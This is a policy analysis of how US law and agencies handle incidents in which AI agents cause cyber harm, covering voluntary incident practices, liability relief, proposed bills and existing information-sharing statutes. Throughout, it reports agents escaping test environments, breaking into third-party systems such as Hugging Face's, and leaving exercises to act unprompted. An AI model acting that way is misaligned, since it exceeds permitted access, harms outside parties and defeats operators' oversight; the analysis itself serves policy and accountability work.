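In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half and took more than a week to reach the people in charge of cybersecurity policy, because it went to an inbox for tips from the public. A known contact who was always on duty could have removed much of that delay without any change in liability. Michael's system would serve the US government, so it would help a foreign victim only if American officials passed the warning on.

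Michael reported progress at a meeting on November 12, but published accounts of it describe no finished rules, deadlines or penalties. A month after he got the assignment, the companies still had no federal definition of what they had to report through his system.

Meanwhile, on October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued a more detailed document, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Hoefer describes its central term, the "super intelligence control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

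In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as appears to be the case with OpenAI's models, which broke out of their test environment and then entered Hugging Face's systems. The visa applications look like only a control incident, because the model left its practice exercise but didn't compromise any State Department system.

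Anthropic's July cases are harder to classify. They were clearly cybersecurity incidents for the organizations whose systems Claude entered. But the exercise told Claude to break into a target and set no limits on where to look, and a human mistake had left the internet connection open. Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. A developer could use the word "uninstructed" to argue that such a case was not a control incident, even though it exposed real data.

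The definition also excludes events caused mainly by an outsider, such as an attacker hiding instructions in text the agent reads. Michael's assignment covers jailbreaks, so his system would have to collect some reports outside the agencies' definition. Unless he reconciles the two, a company could have to use one set of terms for its internal investigation and another for its report to the government.

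The agencies also ask companies to look at control near-misses, which are events that did not become incidents but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. It would presumably qualify if a developer found an open internet connection on a test machine before any agent used it. Reports of such cases could help other developers fix the same fault before it does damage. The document sets up channels for sharing information about both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

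The practices call for logs that are hard to tamper with. After an incident, they call for a company to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, analyze the root cause, write a report on the response, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. These steps address late detection more directly than the October threat or the November recommendation does, but they are voluntary.

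Following the practices would also increase a company's legal exposure. A thorough report may state exactly which safeguard failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. So the government was asking companies to write the documents that would be most damaging in a case against them. This risk is a better argument for some form of relief than the delays in the known cases, most of which had other causes.

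### How far the November recommendation reversed the October order

The November recommendation was a clear change of tone but a much smaller change in law. The October statement had created no enforceable duty, so the officials had no rule to withdraw in November. Neither announcement changed the agencies' existing powers.

The two positions are compatible if only companies that report get relief, as the report-or-hide calculation showed. The October statement is consistent with this, because the leaders condemned late notice, poor fixes and a refusal to take responsibility but did not say they would punish a company merely for having an incident.

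To combine the two, an agency would have to decide how quickly a company must report. If it set a limit of three days from discovery, Anthropic's report on the July break-ins would qualify, but its report to the Philadelphia police would not. Both would qualify under a 15-day limit. OpenAI's notice to Australia would miss either deadline, since it came at least 29 days after the company knew of the incident.

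A time limit that runs from discovery would still not address the months when nobody was looking for incidents. An agency could address them by offering relief only to developers that were already following the October practices, especially those on logs and evidence. Developers would then have a reason to invest in detection before anything went wrong, and the agency could check the discovery date against records that are hard to alter. Nobody involved has announced such a condition.

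The two positions also differ in scope, which is harder to fix. The October demand covered all "incidents involving their models", but the November recommendation covered only cyber incidents. The State Department said the visa applications did not compromise its systems, and the police in Philadelphia found no breach, so perhaps neither event counts as a cyber incident. If agencies apply the term strictly, a developer with a case like the one that provoked the October order would still face the demand to report it but would get no relief. Agencies could close this gap by extending relief to control incidents and near-misses.

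## Reactions and the case for keeping AI companies liable

Few people outside the government appear to have commented publicly on the November recommendation. They had little information about it, because officials met in private and the two main news accounts disagreed about which companies would benefit. Many more people had already taken a position on whether AI companies should pay for the harm their agents cause, and most of them wanted the companies to face more liability.

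### Direct reactions

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covered the recommendation in the November newsletter of its Strategic Technologies Program. CSIS gave no opinion in the part that Newsroom America summarized, but it added details missing from the Bloomberg and Reuters accounts. According to CSIS, the task force wanted agencies to offer at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. If that is correct, the recommendation itself made relief conditional on reporting.

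CSIS described the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, which is closer to Reuters' reading than to Bloomberg's. That description doesn't obviously cover a developer whose own agent broke into someone else's server. The task force also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication. That would help companies even if no agency waived any penalties, because filing similar reports with several regulators costs money.

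CSIS had been more critical before the recommendation. In August, its analyst Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face break-in exposed deep flaws in the AI labs' security practices and the government's oversight of them.

*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post from Emergent, a company that sells AI tools for building apps, supports the recommendation as a pragmatic way to build trust. But it argues that success would depend on whether labs were willing to risk their reputations in exchange for leniency. That is a fair point, since no agency can protect a lab from embarrassment. However, the post gets the date of the meeting wrong, and its writer is a software engineer with no evident role in the policy.

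Some businesses and officials had addressed the underlying problem earlier in the autumn. On November 2, ten days before the meeting, 35 industry groups were urging Congress to keep protecting companies from liability when they give the government information about cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They asked for statutory protection, which is worth more to a company than an agency's promise.

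In September, the FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, had said that companies share too little about attacks and misunderstand what the FBI does with their data. *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026) reported his explanation that the bureau uses the data to help both victims and investigations. His remarks support the officials' claim that worry keeps companies quiet, but they also suggest that if a hacked bank overestimates the danger of calling the FBI, a clear explanation might persuade it to call without any agency giving up a case. An explanation would not reassure a developer whose agent did the hacking, because the FBI might be investigating the developer.

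### What Bessent refused the AI labs

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had opposed such relief two months before the recommendation, telling a House committee on September 15 that AI labs should get no exemption from liability, FedScoop reported. He repeated the point on CNBC the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent objected to labs warning of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event and then asking the government to relieve them of liability. He called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people." He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs could slow down any time they wanted.

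The labs' own requests are less clear. "Liability shield" was Bessent's phrase, and Pringle describes different requests from lab leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling on labs to slow down, and suggested they would need US government support to coordinate globally and make safety standards legally binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted governments to put guardrails around the technology. Neither proposal, as described, would stop the owner of a hacked server from suing.

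Antitrust law may explain some of the confusion. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking it, and the government and private parties can sue them. Labs that wanted to slow down together might seek an antitrust waiver, which would protect them from antitrust suits but leave them liable for what their agents did. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who would soon help lead the task force, expressed doubt about such a waiver in September. His doubt about letting competitors coordinate is little evidence of whether he would be more lenient toward a company that reports a break-in.

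Bessent rejected the idea that the government would take over the labs' responsibility, and the November recommendation, as written, barely conflicts with that. The task force proposed that federal agencies limit their own claims over cyber incidents for about a year, and the people harmed could still sue. If the relief is meant for banks and power companies rather than the labs, there is no conflict.

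Eastland reported in October that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wanted to hold developers financially responsible under existing liability laws, which they thought would work better than new rules. If the administration rejects new rules because existing laws are enough, it undermines its own argument by asking agencies to apply those laws more leniently. Holding developers responsible would then depend more on private lawsuits.

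A supporter of relief could reply that Bessent's approach depends on someone finding out what happened. A lab that expects to pay for every break-in has good reason to prevent them, but also to hide any that occur. OpenAI's management could be held responsible for the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had disclosed it.

### Whether current law reaches developers

Bessent's position also assumes that existing law can hold developers responsible, but legal experts are not sure that it can. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer to whether existing laws let anyone punish AI companies for their agents' hacks. The biggest obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's requirement of intent.

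Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30. He said it was difficult to hold anyone accountable for an agent's hacking when no human intended it, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the hearing and the bill that followed. He added that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models.

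Negligence requires a standard of care but not intent. Eastland found few precedents on how careful a company must be when it develops AI tools, or on who pays when an agent causes damage. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

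In most of the incidents disclosed in 2026, the developer was running the agent, so there was no customer to blame. That will change as banks, retailers and airlines start using agents. Suppose an airline tells an agent to look up its rivals' fares, and the agent guesses the password to a rival's booking system. The airline chose the task and gave the agent internet access, but the developer trained the agent and decided what it should refuse to do. Each can plausibly blame the other, and the rival may have to sue both to find out who pays.

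A malicious user is easier to blame, but the developer's share of the blame is still uncertain. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the Senate subcommittee about an AI model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. The attackers plainly committed a crime, but whether the developer also owed the water company anything depends on what safeguards the law required, and hardly any courts have had to decide that.

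Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, thinks people make too much of the idea that agents go "rogue." He told the House Oversight Committee on December 2 that the Hugging Face incident and others like it trace back to human decisions, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). People designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and the law can require them to take reasonable care. Chilson and METR, which tests advanced models, have also said that companies contributed to the hacks by deliberately lowering their guardrails during tests.

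This is a strong argument for applying negligence law to testing accidents. A developer that switches off a safeguard on purpose can hardly call the result unforeseeable. But the argument does not establish intent under the hacking statute, because a person can choose to run a risky test without meaning to enter anyone's server.

If uncertain law leaves agencies with weak cases against developers, they have little liability to waive. But the same uncertainty also makes relief more valuable, because no developer wants to be the test case, and the first to submit a detailed report gives regulators the facts they need to try a new legal theory. An agency could remove that fear by promising not to use such reports, and it might give up only cases it would have lost anyway.

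Relief would also have to account for incidents where companies share responsibility. In the fare example, the airline might report first and blame the developer for the break-in. An agency would need to decide whether the developer could still qualify for relief by filing its own report. If only the first report counted, each company would have a reason to rush its report.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

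Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to change the hacking statute so that it clearly covers AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that they had introduced a bill to make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Hawley had promoted the idea the day before at the subcommittee hearing he chaired. His call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

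The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, has three main provisions, according to 葉. One would make operators, meaning those who run an agent, criminally and civilly liable if they knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. That description leaves the exact test unclear, because American criminal law treats knowledge and recklessness as different states of mind. Someone acts knowingly if they are practically certain of the result, and recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and ignore it. Hardly any legitimate business runs an agent knowing that it will hack a stranger, but quite a few may be aware that their agents could.

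The bill would be tougher on developers. A developer would face both kinds of liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The leading developers test their models for hacking skills, so they could rarely deny knowing this. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

That resembles a negligence standard, and criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness. It would also be a big change to civil liability, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act currently bars civil suits under the act for negligent software design. Claiming that a developer left out reasonable safeguards is much like claiming negligent design, so the bill would probably have to override that exclusion.

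The remaining provision would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offenses under the act. States do not ordinarily prosecute federal crimes, so state officials would probably bring civil suits. Even so, developers could face cases from dozens of officials whom a federal promise of leniency would not bind.

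Murphy said executives could face prison, but the fines and prison terms are not specified. For a first offense, the current act allows up to five years in prison for intentionally breaking into a computer and recklessly causing serious damage, and up to ten years if the damage is deliberate. The senators may have meant to use those terms or to write new ones.

In the retailer example, the developer was running its own test, so it is also the operator. It did not know that the test environment was open to the internet, so the operator provision would probably not apply. The developer provision might apply, because the company was testing the agent's hacking ability and so knew it could hack, and a jury could well decide that a reasonable company would have checked the connection. The developer provision could therefore criminalize an accident that is probably not a crime under current law.

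Hawley argues that the bill will make big technology companies give more attention to safety by holding them responsible for the damage their agents cause. He is probably right about the period before an incident, because a developer that could face prosecution over an unchecked internet connection is more likely to check it.

After an incident, the same threat encourages silence. In the earlier example with invented figures, a company without relief pays $15 million if it reports the incident and $7.5 million on average if it hides it. Suppose the bill adds $20 million in liability whether or not the company reports. Reporting would then cost $35 million and hiding would cost $13.5 million on average, so the advantage of hiding would nearly triple, from $7.5 million to $21.5 million.

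Prison would make this worse, because a person cannot pass a prison term on to shareholders. An engineer who might go to prison has a reason to hide the problem even from the employer's investigators. 葉 describes no protection for companies or employees that come forward. Congress could add one without giving up the bill's main purpose, for example by reducing the penalty for a developer that reports promptly and helps repair the damage.

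### Strict liability

Some people want to go further than the Hawley-Murphy bill and hold developers strictly liable, which means a company must pay for harm it caused even if it meant no harm and its safeguards were reasonable. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported in October that this idea was gaining support. Many jurisdictions apply strict liability to the owners of dangerous animals, so if a tiger escapes and hurts someone, its owner must pay however strong the cage was.

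The main benefit for the retailer would be a simpler case. The retailer would have to show that the developer's agent caused its losses, but not what a careful developer would have done differently, which is hard to prove when courts have no settled standard and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Strict liability also affects how many risky tests a company chooses to run. A court in a negligence case usually asks whether the company ran the test carefully, and seldom whether it should have run so many. A developer that pays for every break-in has to consider both. And it seems fair for a company that profits from a dangerous activity to bear its costs, especially when the person harmed had no say in it.

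Members of Congress have already proposed making AI developers easier to sue. In 2025, Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue over defective design, failure to warn and unreasonably dangerous products, among other grounds. In October 2026, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The retailer is such a third party because it bought nothing from the developer whose agent entered its server.

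The AI LEAD Act would increase AI developers' liability. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Developers would certainly spend more on lawyers, insurance and testing. Whether that is a net loss depends on how much harm the extra caution prevents, and there is little data on this.

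Kahn objects that strict liability in particular might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Liability might not work for several reasons. A victim that never learns whose agent entered its system cannot sue anyone. Many of the known break-ins also caused little measurable loss, so the damages might be too small to change a large company's behavior. But a cyberattack that shut down a power grid could cost more than a small developer is worth, and the most the law could then threaten is bankruptcy.

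Liability would be particularly difficult for open-source developers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor those users or switch the model off, and users can remove its safeguards. If the developer had to pay for whatever users did, it might stop publishing. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see that as a serious loss. They have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that the models help defenders. Amodei might see a benefit, because he thinks open models are more likely to do harm.

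The worry about customers' businesses follows from shared responsibility. A developer that has to pay when an airline misuses its agent may prefer to offer a fare-comparison service itself, where it can control how the agent behaves. Airlines would then have less choice, and a few AI companies could compete with the businesses they used to supply. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making operators pay for harm caused by their instructions, but that would bring back the arguments about blame that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

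Strict liability would have a mixed effect on incident reporting. A developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it had been careful, so it would have more reason to hide an incident. Once the incident was public, however, the developer would have less reason to hide the cause than under negligence law, because it would owe the same basic damages in private lawsuits whether or not it had been careless. Strict liability might therefore produce fewer but more useful reports, unless the law also heavily penalized concealment.

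### The December House hearing

The House Oversight Committee took up the agents' hacks on December 2, after midterm elections in which anger about AI was prominent. Johnson reported that Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies that create models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they run, and cannot excuse gaps by claiming the models are too strong to control.

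Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, said Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators access. Some Republicans support similar ideas. In November, Republican Representative Celeste Maloy joined two Democrats in outlining the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks and would impose civil penalties for violations.

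Republicans at the hearing mostly wanted regulators to use the laws they already have. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri said he would look for gaps in existing law before considering new regulation, and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and laws against fraud and theft. He also doubted that a rule taking two or three years to write would still fit the technology when it took effect. Chilson agreed that existing law should come first and called for more aggressive action from agencies such as the FTC, which could investigate deceptive practices.

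None of this fits the task force's recommendation very well. The Democrats wanted mandatory reports, while the recommendation relies on companies volunteering them. The case for existing law seems closer to the administration's view, but it calls for more agency enforcement, and the task force had asked for less. Burlison's complaint about slow rulemaking helps the task force a little, since an agency can adopt a leniency policy much faster than Congress can pass a law.

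The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues, shows what a mandatory approach might involve. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (data a system records about its own operation). Investigators could use those records to check a company's account of what its agent did, which they might not be able to do with a purely voluntary report. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters.

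A legal duty to report break-ins would also make hiding them riskier, but a developer that thinks nobody else has noticed one may still stay quiet. Congress could reduce the temptation to do so by requiring the report and barring regulators from using it as evidence against the company that filed it.

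## Laws that already protect companies that share cyber information

Congress has already passed a similar law for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires certain companies to report serious attacks and limits what officials can do with the reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share technical information about threats.

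Both laws bind state officials and courts, which a federal agency's promise of leniency cannot do. But Congress wrote them mainly for victims of attacks. In early December 2026, the 2015 law was days from expiring and CIRCIA's reporting duties had not yet begun.

### What the 2015 law protects

The 2015 information-sharing law covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things like a security vulnerability, a way past a security control, or the harm an incident caused, including what data the intruder took. A defensive measure is something a company applies to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat, such as a rule that blocks traffic from a known attacker. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) excludes measures that damage or break into another organization's system, so the law does not authorize victims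 to hack back.

A company may monitor its own systems for security purposes, or someone else's with written consent. It may also share indicators and defensive measures with other companies and the government. The law allows this despite any other statute. Otherwise, wiretap and privacy rules might make a company's lawyers reluctant to let it record or share network traffic.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over the monitoring or the sharing if the company followed the law's conditions. For example, if a bank gives the government a log of an intruder's activity and a customer sues because the log reveals something about their account, the court must dismiss the case. A lawsuit over the poor security that let the intruder in would still go ahead.

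The conditions, set out in another part of the U.S. Code, are fairly light. The company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and guard it against unauthorized access. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove anything it knows to be personal information not directly related to the threat.

A company that shares with the federal government must also use the right channel, or it loses the protection from lawsuits. Emails, web forms and automated feeds must go through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The exceptions are follow-up discussions of an indicator the company has already shared, and a regulated company's communications with its own federal regulator about a threat. The president can let another agency run an additional channel after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the U.S. Code excludes the Defense Department, including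 the NSA.

That could be a problem for the incident-reporting system that Emil Michael is building, because Michael works at the Pentagon. If AI developers emailed indicators directly to the Pentagon, they could lose their protection from lawsuits over sharing them. Michael could avoid this by having the Department of Homeland Security receive the reports and pass them on.

The law also exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or help each other prevent and investigate attacks. One AI developer could therefore warn another about a fault in a widely used test environment. The exemption would not cover the coordinated slowdown that some lab leaders wanted, because an agreement to hold back products is not an exchange of threat information.

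### How regulators and prosecutors can use what companies share

Indicators that a company gives the federal government are exempt from public-records requests, and the company does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection by sharing them. Federal agencies may use them only for listed purposes, which include protecting computer systems, finding the source of a threat, and preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm.

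The list also includes prosecuting several kinds of crime, such as violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This helps a bank that wants its attacker caught, but a developer whose agent did the hacking would be giving prosecutors information they could use against the developer.

No federal or state agency may use shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. The word "lawful" could make this ban much weaker than it looks, because an agency that brings an enforcement case is claiming that the company broke the law and could argue that the ban does not apply. The company would reply that punishing it is not on the list of permitted uses of shared indicators. The agency might then say that ordering a company to fix its security protects computer systems, which is on the list. A cautious lawyer would not advise a client to rely on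 winning this dispute.

Agencies may also use indicators when they write new cybersecurity rules. Beyond its specific limits, the law does not change regulators' powers, according to the U.S. Code.

### How much sharing the law produced

There is little evidence that legal protection led companies to tell the government more. The main federal program under the law, Automated Indicator Sharing, automatically exchanges indicators between the government's computers and those of participants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) found that the program mainly distributes indicators supplied by government agencies. Companies also contribute, but the paper gives no figures for how much.

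In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the program had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Congress had not weakened the legal protections in those years, so the protections alone were not enough to sustain sharing. In September 2026, nearly eleven years after the law passed, the FBI's cyber chief was still complaining that companies shared too little.

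These facts do not show that the law failed. The law also protects companies that warn each other directly, and the federal program's figures don't include that sharing. Companies might also have shared less without the law. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies may share less if the law expires, and that the market for outside cybersecurity services could collapse without the law's explicit permission to monitor other companies' systems. Comparing sharing before and during one of the law's lapses would be a better test, but the Congressional Research Service reports no such figures.

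Sharing an indicator is also different from reporting an incident. A company can share an attacker's internet address without admitting that the attacker got in. Even if companies shared many indicators, that would be little evidence that they would disclose embarrassing failures, as the task force wants AI developers to do.

### The lapses and the December 11 deadline

Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which expired on September 30, 2025. Congress renewed it on November 12 in the bill that ended a federal government shutdown. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (2025) noted that this extension ran only to January 30, 2026.

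The law then lapsed again for a few days, until Trump signed a spending bill on February 3 that renewed it through September 30, 2026. The renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a post by the law firm Wiley. Retroactive protection helps companies that shared information during a gap, but they could not have known at the time that Congress would provide it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan around the law.

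Another stopgap funding bill moved the law's expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035, arguing that AI threats had made renewal urgent (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

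The main obstacle has been Republican Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, which the business groups also want.

On December 8, three days before the deadline, House leaders released a bipartisan bill to fund the government through March 19, 2027. It would also extend the 2015 law, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The Senate was still negotiating over a larger year-end package. Paul will give up the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may improve the chances of a long renewal. Maggie Hassan is likely to replace him.

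If Congress misses the deadline, the White House memo of December 7 can replace only some of the legal protections companies would lose, because agencies cannot order a court to dismiss a customer's lawsuit over sharing cyber information or stop another company from bringing an antitrust suit.

### CIRCIA's deadlines and protections

Congress passed CIRCIA after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks showed how much the government depended on companies to report attacks voluntarily. A covered company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must also preserve relevant data and update its report until it has resolved the incident.

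The law leaves important details, including which companies and incidents it covers, to a rule that CISA has to write. The law does not cover near-misses, because the U.S. Code excludes events that threaten a system without compromising it.

In return for the report, the company gets several protections:

- Federal, state and local agencies may not use information that they obtained solely through the report to regulate the company, including through enforcement. An agency that accepts reports to CISA as a way of meeting its own reporting rules is exempt from this ban.
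- Nobody may use the report as evidence in court or before a regulator, or demand it in a lawsuit. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company created only to prepare it.
- Courts must dismiss lawsuits based solely on the fact that the company submitted the report.
- The report is exempt from public-records requests and does not waive legal privilege.

These protections are stronger in some ways than those of the 2015 law. The ban on regulatory use is not limited to "lawful" activities. The evidence rule is also new, and it addresses the fear that a frank report will become a plaintiff's strongest evidence. The October practices for AI agents made that fear worse.

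But the protections cover only the report, not the incident. Customers can still sue over weak security and demand the company's ordinary logs and emails. Regulators can still act on facts they learn elsewhere. Prosecutors may use a report to investigate a crime arising from the incident, although they could not show the report itself to a jury.

CIRCIA also gives less protection to companies that keep withholding information than to companies that report. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, and the company's answer gets the same protections as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena. It may then pass the information it obtains this way to regulators or prosecutors for use against the company. The statute therefore makes relief conditional in the same way that worked in the report-or-hide example,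 since a company that stays silent loses a protection it would otherwise have had.

The mandatory part is not in force yet. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In July 2026, CISA expected to finish by September, according to *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026), which attributes the delays partly to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

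The text of the final rule is not public. Companies had asked CISA to cover fewer organizations and to match its requirements to other reporting rules, but it is unclear how much the agency changed the rule, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, another post by Wiley.

The rule could also make the December memo less useful to a bank. Reports that CIRCIA requires would probably not count as voluntary, so the memo might help only with smaller incidents.

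### The AI clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that relied on companies' cooperation. It asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release and barred agencies from requiring licenses for AI products. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it also told the Treasury Department to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, with support from CISA, the NSA and other agencies.

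The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July to get software flaws fixed before attackers can use them. Advanced AI models can find such flaws in large numbers, and Rozen (2026) reported in *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* that officials want developers and essential services to share what they find without duplicating each other's work. The government is building the intake platform with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Subramanian (2026) describes a separate system for distributing information about the flaws in *White House Unveils AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Risks*.

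Neither Defense One nor Subramanian mentions any legal protection for companies that use the clearinghouse. An executive order could not create much, because a president cannot bar private lawsuits without authority from Congress. Users therefore depend mainly on the 2015 law. Information about a software flaw clearly counts as an indicator, so a developer that warns a bank about a flaw through the clearinghouse should be protected from lawsuits over the warning.

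When a developer sends the same information to the government, its legal protection depends on which agency receives it. The Department of Homeland Security helped launch the clearinghouse, so submissions may go through its process. For submissions sent directly to the Treasury to be protected, the president would first have to designate that department, and he could not designate the Pentagon. The published accounts do not explain which agency receives the submissions. A developer that hands over a whole model for testing probably gets no protection from the 2015 law, because a model is not a cyber threat indicator.

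The accounts describe Gold Eagle as a system for fixing software, and it does not appear to be meant for reporting break-ins. A developer could use it to report the weakness that its agent exploited, but the accounts describe no process for investigating why the agent escaped.

### A bank reports someone else's agent

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to exploit a flaw in a bank's payment software and copy customers' account records. The bank tells CISA how the agent got in, which internet addresses it used and what kinds of records it took.

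All of this counts as indicators under the 2015 law. If the bank removes unnecessary personal details and uses the right channel, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing them. The information is exempt from public-records requests, and the bank can warn its competitors without violating antitrust law. The government may also use it to find and prosecute the criminals.

Customers can still sue the bank for not fixing the flaw, and states can still enforce their breach notification laws against it. If the bank's shares trade publicly, it may also have to tell investors about the breach. Once CIRCIA takes effect, the bank's report to CISA could not be used as evidence in any of these cases, although its server logs still could be.

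CIRCIA would do less to protect the bank from its own federal regulator. Banks already have to notify that regulator of serious incidents, so it would not learn about the attack solely from CISA and could open an examination based on the bank's direct notice. Only the regulator can decide to be more lenient about that, and the relief Reuters described could help a bank in this situation.

### A developer reports its own agent

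The 2015 law may not cover the developer whose agent accidentally broke into a retailer's server during a test. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the law does not specifically address AI, and some observers want Congress to expand its definitions.

The existing definitions are probably broad enough. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data, and the definition doesn't require a human attacker or bad intentions. It is harder to determine how much of the developer's report counts as an indicator, because the law covers only what is necessary to describe or identify the threat, the weakness or the harm.

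| Fact in the developer's report | Does the 2015 law cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent guessed the retailer's password | Probably, as a way past a security control |
| The agent copied 50,000 customer records | Probably, as a description of the harm, without the customers' names |
| The test machine had an open internet connection | Perhaps, as a weakness in the developer's procedures |
| An engineer had warned about the connection | Probably not, because the threat can be described without it |
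| The developer had told the public that its tests were isolated | No |

The law is most likely to cover facts that help other companies defend themselves, and it largely does not cover the facts that would matter most to the FTC or a plaintiff's lawyer. A developer could send only the technical details, but then the government would not learn why the accident happened.

Even for the facts it covers, the law protects the developer only against lawsuits over the sharing. The retailer and its customers can still sue over the break-in. The FTC can argue that the developer's conduct was unlawful, and prosecutors can use the indicators in a hacking case.

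CIRCIA fits the developer less well than the bank, because the duty to report falls on a covered company that "experiences" an incident, and here the retailer experienced it. So even if the final rule covers large AI developers, this one might not have to report what its agent did to the retailer.

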